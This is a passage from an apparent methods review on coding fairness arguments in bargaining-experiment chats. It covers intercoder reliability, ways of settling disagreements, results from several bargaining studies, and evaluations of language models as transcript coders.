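Coders' labels can also be compared only if they are labelling the same units. Srnka and Koeszegi checked this separately. Guetzkow's U is the difference between the numbers of units that two coders find, divided by the sum of those numbers, so 0 means that the totals match. It was 0.008 after the first attempt. But coders can find the same number of units in different places, and a comparison of the text itself showed only 89 per cent agreement. This rose to 97 per cent after the second attempt.

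There is no agreed standard for how high kappa should be. Wegener (2021), in *How to Analyze Communication Data from Laboratory Experiments*, uses a popular scale by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, on which kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, those up to 0.80 are substantial and those above that are almost perfect. Wegener recommends at least substantial agreement. Srnka and Koeszegi, however, found 0.65 unsatisfactory after their first round of coding and rewrote their scheme. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on how the labels will be used. A study that compares very common arguments with very rare ones can accept more errors than one that looks for a small difference between two groups.

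### How researchers settle disagreements

Researchers must decide how to treat messages that the coders labelled differently before analysing the results. They can accept a label if either coder gave it, or only if both did. They can also ask a third coder and follow the majority, or have the original coders discuss each case. In the need example, 18 messages count as appeals to need under the either-coder rule and 8 under the both-coder rule. If a third coder or a discussion settles only the ten disputed messages, the total will be between 8 and 18. The measured frequency of need can therefore be anything from 4 to 9 per cent, although the raw agreement was 95 per cent.

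The choice matters just as much in real data. Baranski and Cox count an argument if at least one coder recorded it. Their first coder recorded 245 appeals to proportionality (desert) and their second recorded 291, with agreement on 90.84 per cent of the 1,964 possible uses. These figures imply that both coders recorded the argument 178 times, the first alone 67 times and the second alone 113 times. The either-coder rule gives 358 appeals, about twice as many as the both-coder rule.

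The rule can also change how common one argument appears relative to another, because the either-coder rule inflates counts most for the labels with the lowest agreement. The same calculation for proposals to form a minimum winning coalition gives 202 under the either-coder rule and 135 under the both-coder rule. Appeals to desert are 77 per cent more common than those proposals under the either-coder rule, but only 32 per cent more common under the both-coder rule.

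Baranski and Cox repeated their analysis with the both-coder rule and report no meaningful difference. The main associations keep the same direction, but some change in size. In sessions with hidden contributions, a proposer's appeal to desert was associated with a rise in an index of how closely the proposed division matched contributions. The rise was 0.10 with the either-coder rule and 0.20 with the both-coder rule. The either-coder rule probably weakened the association by including some chats in which the proposer hadn't really made the argument.

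Discussion can correct slips that a mechanical rule would leave in place. Srnka and Koeszegi's coders reread the negotiations and discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. But the more senior or stubborn coder may win the argument. Dowie and colleagues wanted to avoid forced consensus, so they referred disagreements to two other members of the research team. With either method, researchers need to calculate kappa or alpha from the original labels, because agreement after a successful discussion is always perfect.

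Researchers can also leave out disputed messages, as Wegener recommends when the labels will train a classifier. This makes sense for training, but it can distort a count of arguments if some arguments are harder to recognise than others. In the need example, dropping the ten disputed messages would leave 8 appeals to need among 190 messages, close to the result of the both-coder rule.

### Paying readers to agree

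Houser and Xiao (2010), in *Classification of natural language messages using a coordination game*, propose replacing a few trained coders with many paid readers. As Wegener describes the method, each reader assigns every message to a category and earns money when their choice matches the most common one among the other readers. The most common choice becomes the message's label. The idea comes from an online game in which two strangers see the same picture and score points by typing the same word for it.

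Houser and Xiao first applied their classification game to messages from a trust game, in which one player could write to a partner before deciding whether to do something costly that would probably benefit the partner. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, who ran the trust experiment, had sorted the messages into promises and empty talk themselves, which Houser and Xiao criticised as subjective. Houser and Xiao compared their classification game with a standard content analysis and with self-classification. They argue that it has advantages over both, possibly because the readers have money at stake.

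For fairness arguments, the main weakness is that the game rewards the most popular reading, which may not be the one the codebook requires. Suppose a message says, "It's only fair that I get 80, since I supplied most of the units." A reader who recognises the appeal to desert might still choose equality, expecting other readers to notice only the word "fair". If enough readers think this way, they will be paid for the wrong answer. Clear definitions reduce this danger but don't remove it. The method is better suited to finding out how the other negotiator probably understood a message, because the researcher then wants an ordinary reader's first impression.

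Financial incentives don't make difficult messages easy to code, either. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested several financial and social incentives on online workers doing a content analysis. The workers did better than chance overall, but their results varied considerably with the difficulty of the task. Cost is another limit. Wegener considers the coordination game practical only for small sets of messages, and notes that many experimenters use fewer readers than Houser and Xiao did. Wegener also cites evidence that an average of four non-experts are needed to match the quality of one expert's labels.

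### Mistakes and ambiguous messages

Some disagreements occur because a coder overlooked something. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push them, the first coder reviewed their own labels before a second person coded the transcripts. For the two codes to which the review added most, kappa with the second person was 0.83 and 0.80, but it would have been 0.33 and 0.26 with the original labels. Since only the first coder's labels had changed, the low original figures mainly reflected omissions rather than differences in interpretation.

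Training reduces mistakes too. Dowie and colleagues taught their scheme to a project manager who had never coded anything. After one session, the manager's labels for 50 statements had an alpha of 0.82 against an experienced coder's. After three sessions, the alpha was 0.93 on 150 new statements.

Other disagreements remain however careful the coders are. Wegener's example is "okay", which may be a promise or empty talk depending on the question it answers. Reading the previous message will often settle that case, but it won't always help with fairness arguments. In *Meeting Needs. An Experimental Study on Need-Based Justice and Inequality* (Pritzlaff-Scheele and Zauchner, 2017), groups of five people with unequal holdings discussed in writing how to distribute another 20 tokens. Participants often combined need and equality into a single standard, and balancing the two seemed to matter more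 to them than just meeting needs. Someone who says "give it to whoever has least" might want to help a person who can't manage or to narrow the gap, and may not have distinguished between these aims.

When two coders disagree, a practical test is to have each reread the message and point to the words and the codebook rule that support their label. If one coder withdraws their label, that label was a mistake. If both can defend their labels, either the codebook needs another rule or the message is ambiguous. An ambiguous message should keep both labels or go into a separate category, because choosing one would make the speaker's position look clearer than it was. With many readers, the size of the split is also useful information. A message that 48 of 50 readers call an appeal to need differs from one that only 26 do, even though the majority label is the same.

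### Can coders agree and still be wrong?

Labels can be reliable, meaning that coders apply them consistently, without being valid, meaning that they capture what the researcher wants to measure. In CaSiNo, Other-Need has the highest alpha of any label, but the need labels also cover mere preferences. Coders can therefore agree almost perfectly on Other-Need and still overstate how often people appeal to need.

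Dowie and colleagues' scheme is even more reliable. In the 32 simulated negotiations of their main study, alpha ranged from 0.88 to 1, and it was 1 in half of them. This may be partly because one of the two coders had helped design the scheme, and partly because its categories are broad. Across all 40 negotiations, 44 per cent of statements fell into a single category for providing or clarifying information in a rational way. "I supplied 80 of the units" and "my users need at least 70" would probably both go there. The scheme may be valid for studying how business negotiators exchange information, but it can't show which idea of fairness they hold.

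Merging categories usually raises agreement for the same reason. In *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), in which AI models coded emotional support conversations, merging ten labels into three raised average kappa from 0.63 to 0.72. Merging equality, desert, need and efficiency into "fairness" would probably raise agreement too, but it would lose the distinctions the coding was meant to draw.

Researchers can test validity by changing the facts of the negotiation. They might tell half the pairs that one party needs a minimum of 70 units and give the other pairs no minimum. Coders who don't know which pairs are which should find many more appeals to need in the first group. If they find about as many in both, either the negotiators are inventing needs or the label also covers ordinary preferences. Rereading the labelled messages should show which.

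## Which reasons do people give when they bargain, and do the reasons predict the division?

The reasons people give when they bargain depend largely on the facts of the situation. In coded experiments, people who have contributed to a fund argue about contributions, and people with known needs mention those needs. Appeals to equality are common in both cases, but they almost vanished in an experiment where people divided money that none of them had contributed and a majority could leave the others with nothing. The reasons often correlate with the division, though some of the correlations are weak and only one of the experiments described here assigned the reasons at random.

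### Fairness talk and equal shares

*Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining* (McGinn, Milkman and Nöth, 2009) analyses 194 negotiations in which three players represented firms that could merge. A merger of all three was worth 400 points, and smaller mergers were worth less. The players had ten minutes to decide who would merge and how to share the points. They made binding offers and could write anything in a chat that all three could read.

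Three raters labelled every message. Fairness talk meant using the word "fair" or a synonym, or mentioning an equal division. Competitive reasoning meant explaining or questioning the thinking behind a move, as in "you're not in much of a position to bargain". Social talk covered greetings and questions about Thanksgiving plans. The average negotiation had one fairness message and three to four competitive ones, and 30 negotiations had no messages.

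McGinn and colleagues measured how far each division was from an equal one:

d = √[(a/400 − 1/3)² + (b/400 − 1/3)² + (c/400 − 1/3)²]

Here a, b and c are the points each player received. The distance is 0.02 for a division of 140, 130 and 130, and 0.20 for one of 200, 100 and 100.

Negotiations with a larger proportion of fairness messages ended closer to equality, but the difference was small. An increase of one standard deviation in that proportion went with a fall of 0.013 in the distance from an equal split, about as much as if the player with the most points gave four of the 400 points to the other two. The odds of an exactly equal split were 86 per cent higher. McGinn and colleagues conclude that purely social talk had no material effect on the division, but in their results it also went with 70 per cent higher odds of an equal split. Competitive reasoning had no clear relation to the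 final division, but it went with less equal first deals in the 89 negotiations where two firms merged before dealing with the third.

Part of the link between fairness talk and equal shares comes from the coding. The message "do y'all wanna split 3-ways?" counts as fairness talk, but it is also an offer. If the others accept, the coders have recorded the same event twice, once as a reason and once as an outcome. The correlation might be weaker under the stricter rule described earlier, which requires a reason and not just a proposal.

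The payoffs also limited what negotiators could achieve by talking. In one version of the game, a merger between the strongest firm and either of the others was worth 300 points, while a merger between the two weaker firms was worth only 150. None of the 40 negotiations in that version ended in an equal split.

In this first study the players chose their own words, so the talk about fairness may have come from people who already wanted to split equally. The second study removed most of that choice. Another 126 people played 126 negotiations with a single set of payoffs. In the two minutes before bargaining, each player had to send at least five messages from a menu. One menu had 13 messages about fairness, such as "Equal money!", and the other had 13 competitive ones, such as "This is a competition." Both menus had the same four neutral messages, such as "Howdy". The players then bargained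 for three minutes and could write freely.

Of the 57 negotiations with the fairness menu, 30 per cent ended in an equal three-way split, compared with 9 per cent of the 69 with the competitive menu. Because McGinn and colleagues assigned the menus at random, differences between the players are unlikely to explain the gap. Unlike the first study, the second therefore supports the causal claim that what people say before bargaining can change how they divide the money.

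The experiment had no group with a neutral menu of messages, so the fairness messages may have raised the number of equal splits, the competitive messages may have lowered it, or both. The competitive menu also mixed different kinds of messages. "A and B are in the stronger position, C" gave players information about the game, while "A three-way deal is the way to make the most money total" is an appeal to efficiency. Each person played three rounds, so the 126 negotiations were not fully independent.

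### Arguing from contributions

The merging firms had no contributions or needs to argue about. In the experiment by Baranski and Cox, each of three members could invest up to 50 tokens in a common fund before a proposer divided it. Everyone could see what each member had invested in some sessions, but only the total in others. The table shows how often people made each argument, as a percentage of the bargaining rounds in which anyone used the chat.

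| Argument | Who made it | Contributions hidden | Contributions visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Proposer | 17.9 | 31.6 |
| | At least one voter | 24.6 | 47.1 |
| Equality | Proposer | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| | At least one voter | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Leaving one member out | Proposer | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| | At least one voter | 23.5 | 20.4 |

These counts are generous, because one coder's label was enough and the equality label includes proposals to split equally that gave no reason. Voters appealed to desert much more often than to equality when contributions were visible, but the order reversed when contributions were hidden. An argument from contribution may seem less promising when the listener can't check it, but the difference in appeals to desert between the two conditions was not statistically significant for either proposers or voters.

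When contributions were hidden, people could lie about them, but most did not. At least one member reported a contribution in 80 per cent of bargaining rounds, and all three did in about 27 per cent. Inflated claims made up 24 per cent of the statements, and people who had invested little were the most likely to exaggerate. The correlation between stated and actual contributions was still 0.84, so proposers could use the reports as a rough guide to who had contributed what. When contributions were hidden, average investment was 25 tokens with chat and 15 without it.

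The 0.84 correlation concerns whether factual claims were true and doesn't show that the speakers believed in desert. Someone who invested 50 tokens has good reason to report it accurately, whether they think contributions should be rewarded or just want a bigger share.

Baranski and Cox measured the divisions with the index mentioned earlier, which equals 1 when shares match contributions. If members contributed 50, 30 and 10 tokens, for example, an equal division would score about 0.69. When contributions were hidden, the index was 0.09 higher if a voter appealed to desert, close to the 0.10 already reported for a proposer's appeal. When contributions were visible, the difference was only about 0.04 for a proposer's appeal and less than 0.01 for a voter's. Proposers who could see the contributions tended to reward them even without chat. The index averaged 0.80 in sessions with visible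 contributions and no chat, compared with 0.70 in sessions with hidden contributions and chat.

Appeals to equality had almost no relation to the index, with coefficients of about −0.01 for both proposers and voters. The index measures closeness to a proportional division, so it can't show whether people who called for equal shares got them. When the analysis included appeals to equality, the coefficients for desert fell to about 0.05 and were no longer clearly different from zero.

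Calls to leave someone out were more strongly related to the division. The predicted chance that every member got back at least what they had invested was 81 per cent when nobody made such a call, 68 per cent when only a voter did, and 50 per cent when only the proposer did.

### Arguing from need

In Neuhofer's experiments, each person needed a threshold number of points, which the others knew. Some groups could chat freely, while others could only exchange numerical proposals. In one experiment people met new partners in every round, and in the other they stayed in the same group. The table gives the percentage of divisions of each type, leaving out rounds with too few points to meet every threshold.

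| Division | Strangers, numbers only | Strangers, chat | Same group, numbers only | Same group, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger share for the person in the middle | 37.5 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 6.2 |
| Equal between two people, nothing for the third | 19.8 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| Equal among all three | 21.9 | 31.5 | 27.6 | 32.7 |
| Everyone's threshold met, but unequal | 19.8 | 36.4 | 35.3 | 53.1 |
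| Other | 1.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Chat raised the share of need-based divisions by about 17 percentage points among strangers and 18 in lasting groups. It also cut the share of divisions that favoured the person in the middle, which Neuhofer calls entitlement-based, by more than half. Meeting everyone's threshold takes some coordination, because the group has to decide what to do with any points left over. Neuhofer suggests that this is why chat helps more with need than with equality, which requires only simple arithmetic.

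In both chat conditions, people sent more messages about equality than about need, although need-based divisions were the most common type. Among strangers, coders found 176 messages about equal shares for all three and 170 about need, 43 of which rejected or disputed it. In the lasting groups, the totals were 172 and 134.

Mentioning equality changed the predicted division much more than mentioning need did. Among strangers, if nobody raised any of the topics Neuhofer analysed, the predicted chance of a need-based division was 60 per cent. If someone mentioned equal shares for all three, that chance fell to 10 per cent, and the chance of an equal division rose from about 7 to 76 per cent. Mentioning need raised the chance of a need-based division only from 60 to about 68 per cent. Everyone could already see the thresholds on their screen, so people may have taken them into account without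 discussing them.

### When nobody defends the rule

The coders found no argument in Neuhofer's chats that the person in the middle should get more. Yet the percentages in the table imply that 37 of the 324 divisions in the chat conditions gave that person a larger share. Position therefore seems to have determined about one division in nine, but a researcher who inferred the rules from the chats alone would conclude that it played no part.

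The silence has at least two explanations. People may have believed that a better position justifies a larger share but thought it would sound bad to say so. Or they may not have believed this at all. The person in the middle could have received more through self-interest alone, because the other two had to outbid each other to avoid being left out. Neuhofer classifies these divisions by their outcome, which is the same in both cases. A researcher can report that the division favoured the stronger position, but not that anyone considered this fair.

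The chats did contain an indirect sign of the eventual division. Among strangers, when someone referred to themselves and one partner as a pair, the predicted chance of a division favouring the middle rose from 16 to 46 per cent, and the chance of a need-based division fell from 60 to 21 per cent. A codebook restricted to principles of fairness would miss phrases like "the two of us", which don't justify a division but make clear who would be left out.

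People sometimes cite their power openly. McGinn and colleagues took the messages on their competitive menu from real negotiations, including "Since I am in a better position I should benefit more." Players may have found this easier to say when they were acting as firms in a takeover. The absence of a reason from a transcript may therefore reflect what people feel able to say in that setting more than the rules they follow.

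### How the rules of the game change the reasons

When people divide money that none of them contributed, the voting rule can almost completely change what they say. Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, gave groups of five students 250 tokens to divide. After a chat, a randomly chosen proposer suggested a division, which needed three of the five votes to pass. If it failed, the fund shrank by a fifth and the group tried again. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, used the same design with students from the same university but required all five votes.

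Under majority rule, the proposer needed only two other votes, and the voters competed to offer theirs. By the end, fewer than 5 per cent of participants in each game argued for fairness. Voters asked for a specific amount in return for their vote, usually in a private message such as "I'll vote for you if you give me 50". In the last five games, 93 per cent of conversations included such a request. The proposer's average share was 144 tokens, compared with 110 in sessions without chat. Majority rule doesn't always drive out appeals to fairness. Baranski and Cox's groups also decided by majority, but their members had paid into the fund themselves, and they often appealed to equality and desert.

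Under unanimity, nobody could be left out, so voters had no reason to undercut one another. Messages about fairness appeared in 80 per cent of conversations in the last five games, and messages about self-interest in 21 per cent. Almost all the discussion was public. Proposers offered exactly equal shares 88 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent in sessions without chat.

The 5 per cent is a share of participants and the 80 per cent is a share of conversations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A conversation among five people counts if it contains one fairness message. But this isn't the main reason for the difference, since about three quarters of the voters who discussed the game publicly under unanimity argued for fairness. It's also unlikely that the students in only one of the experiments cared about equality. Under majority rule, someone who insisted on an equal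 share was asking for more than a rival who would accept 40 tokens, and risked getting nothing.

The audience also matters. *The role of communication in fair division with subjective claims* (Gantner, Horn and Kerschbamer, 2019) studied 792 students in groups of three. Each student had earned two, three or four points in a general-knowledge quiz, and the group's points determined how much money it had to share. The groups divided the money under four procedures, including bargaining that required everyone's consent. Groups had either a public chat, only private chats between pairs, a choice between the two, or no chat.

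Low contributors asked for equal shares in 25 per cent of cases when the chat was public and 48 per cent when it was private, meaning that only one other person could read the message. High contributors proposed shares in proportion to contributions in 30 per cent of cases in public and 40 per cent in private. Both groups were more likely to use the principle that favoured them when the chat was private.

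Some of this increase may have occurred because people who talked more had more chances to make any argument. People with only private chats had to tell each partner separately, and their groups exchanged about 16 relevant lines on average, compared with 10 in public. The groups that could choose their channel provide a better comparison. In those groups, proposals for proportional shares made up 15 per cent of private talk and 9 per cent of public talk, while proposals for equal shares made up 6 per cent of private talk and 11 per cent of public talk. However, only 8 per cent of these groups' messages were private, so the evidence is limited.

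Unequal bargaining power can also prompt people to talk about fairness. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) had 144 participants bargain in groups of three by public chat. All three together could earn 100 points. One "big" player was needed for any deal and could instead earn 10, 30 or 90 points with just one of the others, depending on the session. When that figure was 90, the big player could credibly threaten to leave one of them out, and one standard theory predicts a big player's share of 90 points. Big players averaged about 41, compared with 34 and 35 in the other two sessions. Equal splits were the most common outcome in all three sessions. Fairness arguments were relatively frequent, especially where power was more unequal.

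People can appeal to efficiency only when some divisions produce more than others. In Agranov and Tergiman's games, every division that passed at the first vote shared out the same 250 tokens, so the only possible efficiency argument was to avoid delay. In the games of McGinn and colleagues and of Lu and Stancsics, leaving someone out reduced the total, so a player could defend a three-way deal as efficient as well as fair. Conversation length may also matter. Neuhofer cites an experiment by Neumann, Stephan and Vogt in which people emphasised equality in short conversations and efficiency in longer ones.

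Equality and efficiency can also conflict. In the computing example, an equal split would be inefficient. Lu and Stancsics review experiments with unrestricted chat, including one by Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, and note that fairness concerns typically matter and can lead to inefficient results. A game with a fixed sum of money can't show how people argue about this trade-off.

How often people give a reason therefore depends partly on the game. If 5 per cent of people appeal to fairness in one game, we can't infer how many believe in it, or how many would appeal to it in a negotiation with different rules.

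### Did the talk cause the division?

In Agranov and Tergiman's two experiments, fairness talk and equal divisions were both common under unanimity and rare under majority rule, so pooling the conversations would produce a strong correlation that the voting rule could explain. Within the unanimity experiment, groups that talked about fairness were not significantly more likely to propose an equal split, although their proposers kept about 1.5 tokens less. So many of the proposals in that experiment were equal that there was little variation to explain.

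In the last five games under unanimity, 12 of the 75 groups with access to the chat reached a proposal without using it, and more than 80 per cent of those proposals were equal too. Equal proposals were rare in sessions without chat, so the opportunity to talk clearly mattered. But by the end, participants seem to have learned what the others would accept and no longer needed to hear the argument. Comparing groups that used the chat with groups that had it but didn't use it would therefore underestimate the effect of talk. Agranov and Tergiman say that their data cannot establish causation.

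The division a proposer has chosen can also affect the reasons given. In Baranski and Cox's experiment, a proposer who had already decided to reward contributions might appeal to desert in the chat before submitting the proposal. The appeal would then predict the division without influencing it. Voters' appeals are better evidence of persuasion, because voters don't write the proposal. But a voter may be more likely to appeal to desert after hearing that the proposer is sympathetic to it.

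People may also argue for fairness because they expect an unfair result. Lu and Stancsics found more fairness arguments where power was more unequal, and the big player's average share was highest where power was most unequal. Players who could be dropped probably had more to complain about, so these averages don't show that talking about fairness makes divisions less equal. The study tested each level of power in only one session of 36 people, so differences between sessions may also have played a part.

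The first proposal sometimes matters more than the reason given for it. In Gantner and colleagues' public chats, 78 per cent of groups whose first proposal was equal agreed on it. When the first proposal was unequal but gave more to those who had contributed more, 74 per cent of groups agreed on it. People may have accepted the first reasonable suggestion to settle the matter quickly. If so, a coder would find that appeals to equality precede equal divisions and appeals to desert precede unequal ones, even if neither argument had persuaded anyone.

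The most direct way to deal with these problems is to randomly assign what people can say, as McGinn and colleagues did in their second study. Players with the fairness menu had to send its messages whatever they believed, and equal splits were still more common than with the competitive menu. An effect of talk therefore isn't evidence of a motive, because words that can affect a division when speakers haven't freely chosen them can also do so when speakers choose them for strategic reasons.

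Before the chat, Gantner and colleagues privately asked each student what division would be fair. In groups with one low, one medium and one high contributor, the answers gave the high contributor about 40 per cent on average, between an equal share and the proportional share of 44 per cent. These judgements did not differ between the groups with and without chat, but the high contributors' opening claims did. Without chat, they asked for about 2 percentage points more than the group's average judgement of their fair share, and with chat they asked for 1.5 to 2 points less. They may have changed their minds during the conversation or wanted to look generous, but we can't tell which from their messages or claims.

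Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely control the talk or ask for private judgements in advance, and they often have no transcript. Baranski and Cox describe field data on how people negotiate shares of joint profits as virtually non-existent. The one exception they mention is a study by van Dolder and colleagues of a television quiz show in which contestants bargained over their team's winnings. Treaties and other written agreements are easier to find, but they record only what the parties accepted. The Montreal Protocol, for example, combines proportional cuts with help for developing countries, but its text doesn't show who argued for each principle or whether the arguments changed anyone's position.

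## Can a language model do the coding?

An LLM coder is a large language model that applies a codebook to transcripts. On messages from economic experiments, LLM coders have agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, at less than a fifth of the cost. They did worse on the bargaining categories closest to fairness arguments until researchers gave them definitions of the negotiators' shorthand. None of the tests described here had separate labels for desert, need and efficiency, so anyone who wants to code all four appeals still has to check the model's labels against human ones.

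### Three models, five runs each

Baranski and colleagues tested LLM coders on three experiments whose messages researchers had already coded by hand. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, researchers had coded the messages for promises. In an experiment by Brandts, Cooper and Weber, leaders wrote to their groups to encourage more effort. In Baranski and Haas's bargaining game, three people chatted in public and private windows, and one of them proposed a division of 30 dollars that a majority had to approve. Together the experiments supplied 1,202 messages and conversations.

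The LLM coders were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, from three different companies. Each received the instructions the participants had seen and the category definitions. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently, each one coded everything five times. The most common of its five answers became that model's label, and the most common label among the three models became the final one. Suppose GPT-4o outputs "yes" in four runs, Gemini in three and DeepSeek in none. Only 7 of the 15 runs produce "yes", but the final label is still "yes" because two of the three models have that label.

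Three research assistants per experiment then coded the same material from the same instructions. They reported 67 hours of work over more than five weeks and cost more than $1,000. The models took about seven and a half hours and cost $185.

### When is a model's coding good enough?

Most studies of LLM coders treat human labels as the right answers and count how often the model matches them. Baranski and colleagues object that people often disagree about what a message means, so a model can't match all of them. They propose two tests instead. A model passes the agreement test if its labels differ from a human coding no more than two separate human codings differ from each other. It passes the conclusions test if analyses using its labels reproduce the statistical results of the original papers.

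A small mathematical model shows why the agreement test isn't enough. It treats a human label as a noisy signal of the truth and the LLM coder's label as, at worst, a noisy copy of the human one, since developers train language models to imitate people. Suppose half the messages really contain a promise, and each human coder is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Two human coders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

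0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

This gives a kappa of 0.64. Now suppose the LLM coder reproduces the first person's label 82 per cent of the time. It passes the agreement test, but the probability that its label is correct is only

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

Less accurate labels make real relationships look weaker. In the example, people are 15 percentage points more likely to act after a message that really contains a promise. If each label is right with probability q, the measured gap will average 15 × (2q − 1) points, which is 12 for the human labels and 7.7 for the LLM coder's. Baranski and colleagues simulated 2,500 samples of 225 messages each, and the LLM coder passed the agreement test in 49 per cent of them. In 36 per cent of the samples where it passed, the relationship was statistically significant with only one of the two sets of labels, almost always the human set.

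Pure copying is an extreme assumption. A model that reads the messages itself, as accurately as a person does, would do equally well on both tests. But researchers can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether a model is copying or reading the messages.

### How well did the models do?

Across 16 categories, the average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the new human coding, and 0.682 between the new human coding and the original coding. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the original coders had worked from different instructions. When Baranski and colleagues paired one person with one model, both using the same instructions, the average kappa was 0.681, compared with 0.668 for two people, so a model was on average about as good as a second research assistant.

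The bargaining experiment is the most relevant to fairness arguments, and its results were more mixed. The table gives kappa for its four categories, and the last column shows the effect of a better prompt, described below.

| Category | New and original human coding | Models and new human coding | The same, with shorthand explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something for all three members | 0.728 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
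| One member left with nothing | 0.536 | 0.462 | 0.758 |
| Playing the voters off against each other | 0.398 | 0.780 | 0.832 |
| Voters planning a deal for the next round | 0.725 | 0.749 | 0.747 |

With the basic prompt, the models fell short of the human benchmark on both categories that concern who gets a share. "Something for all three" is the category closest to an appeal to equality, but it is much broader and includes the proposal "1/12/17?", which is neither an equal split nor a reason. The kappa of 0.638 therefore measures how well the models recognised a type of offer, and they might do better or worse at recognising an argument for it. The participants had contributed nothing to the 30 dollars and had no assigned needs, so the codebook had no labels for desert or need.

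In the conclusions test, Baranski and colleagues re-estimated 12 results from the three papers. The models' labels and the new human labels gave the same direction of effect in all 12 and agreed on significance in 10, counting any p-value below 0.1 as significant. The new and original human labels agreed on direction in 11 and on significance in 9, so the models did well by this standard. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, however, the models' labels and the new human labels agreed on significance in only 8. In the other four, the relationship was significant with the human labels but not with the models' labels, as one would expect if the models' labels were noisier.

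The three models were no longer among the best when the paper appeared in June 2026, and Baranski and colleagues say they would probably choose others if they started again. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### What does the prompt need to contain?

The bargainers often wrote in shorthand, such as "50-50 me you?" The research assistants easily saw that this left the third person with nothing, but the models often missed it. The models recorded a proposal to leave someone out in 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the research assistants.

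Baranski and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. Adding examples on which all the human coders agreed left kappa for this category at 0.420, and having each model rewrite the instructions in its own words left it at 0.489. Explaining the shorthand raised it to 0.758. They explained, for example, that "$15 each" excludes someone, because two $15 shares use up the whole $30, while "$10 each" includes everyone, and that "split equally" in a private chat means a two-way split. A coder looking for appeals to equality also needs the rule about "split equally".

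These figures probably overstate how well the improved prompt would work on new conversations. Baranski and colleagues wrote the explanations after reading cases in which the models and the research assistants had disagreed, and then measured the improvement on the same data. But the explanations follow from the rules of the game, so much of the gain should carry over. Researchers could find such a problem by hand-coding only a sample. In 97 per cent of simulations, hand-coding a random tenth of the bargaining data gave a kappa below 0.6 for this category.

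A model's accuracy on invented examples can greatly overstate its accuracy on real transcripts. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (Friedman, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project, which began in 2022, when the available models were far weaker. The team simplified the *NegotiAct* scheme to 19 codes and wrote 770 sentences, each a clear example of one code. Without any training, two small models coded about 20 per cent of them correctly. Claude 2, with the definitions and most of the sentences in its prompt, coded 96 per cent of the remaining sentences correctly. On four real transcripts, it matched the human coders only 30 per cent of the time. Real negotiators speak in fragments, and the meaning of a remark often depends on what came before it.

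Friedman and colleagues replaced the invented sentences with five real transcripts that people had already coded, using a different scheme with 13 codes. The match rate rose to 70 per cent, and to 73 per cent with Claude 3 Opus and some other adjustments. Having fewer codes to choose from may explain part of the improvement. On transcripts from two other simulated negotiations, the rate fell to 65 per cent, so a prompt that works for one negotiation needs checking before use on another. The model was especially likely to confuse "information" with "substantiation", the label for supporting arguments. This would matter for fairness research, since "I supplied 80 units" may be a fact offered in passing or the start of an appeal to desert.

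Some of the mismatches were human mistakes. For their mismatch analysis, Friedman and colleagues had new coders look at 100 randomly chosen disagreements. The new coders saw both labels and the two preceding turns, but not which label came from the model, and they preferred the model's label 68 per cent of the time. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the model's true accuracy was about 91 per cent, because 73 + 0.68 × 27 = 91. The same method gives 82 per cent for the other two simulations. These estimates are generous because they assume that the model and the original coders were right whenever they agreed, and because the new coders had to choose between two labels that might both have been wrong.

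More recent evidence suggests that researchers can put a good human codebook straight into the prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) did this in *Much Ado about Prompting* with codebooks for promises and for levels of strategic reasoning, and the four models they tested agreed with human coders on 82 to 88 per cent of messages. They scored the models only on messages that two people had labelled alike, which removed many of the hardest cases. Changing the prompt's format or wording, or telling the model to play a role, had no consistent effect. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help and sometimes made the results worse.

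Detailed definitions helped most with strategic reasoning, a technical idea that the models were less likely to have learned from ordinary text. They may also help with appeals to need, because the codebook defines need more narrowly than everyday usage does. The prompt should state that restriction and give examples of arguments that meet the definition and arguments that don't. Small models sometimes did worse with the longer instructions, which is a reason to use a large one.

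### A fairness label checked on 40 rounds

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about fairness arguments. They compared human labels with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 40 rounds from 10 of their negotiation games. For the "fairness appeal" tag, kappa was 0.66. The human labels included the tag in 20 per cent of rounds and Gemini's in 27.5 per cent. Only one table of counts fits these figures:

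| | Gemini: appeal | Gemini: no appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: appeal | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Human: no appeal | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 11 | 29 | 40 |

The model and the human coding agreed on 35 of the 40 rounds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa, using the same approximation as for human coders earlier, runs from about 0.38 to 0.94, so the true figure could be poor or excellent. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the rounds came from only 10 games, and an agent that mentions fairness in one round may well do so again in the next. Changing a single label also shifts kappa visibly, which would have been 0.74 if Gemini had tagged the one appeal it missed and 0.57 if it had missed one more.

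The evidence that Gemini labels too many rounds is also weak. Gemini added four tags that the human coding lacked and omitted one. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. With 400 rounds and the same error rates, the interval for kappa would shrink to about 0.57 to 0.75, and the excess of tags would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

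Agreement was lower when the coder also had to identify which agent had made the appeal, with kappas of 0.55 for one agent and 0.63 for the other. For the second agent, the human labels recorded appeals in three rounds and Gemini's labels recorded them in six. A researcher who wants to compare an agent's reasons with its offers needs labels for each speaker, and high agreement on whole rounds doesn't guarantee that those labels are reliable. The tag also covers any mention of fairness as a reason, so agreement on it doesn't show how well a model can distinguish desert from need.

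### Do models make the same mistakes?

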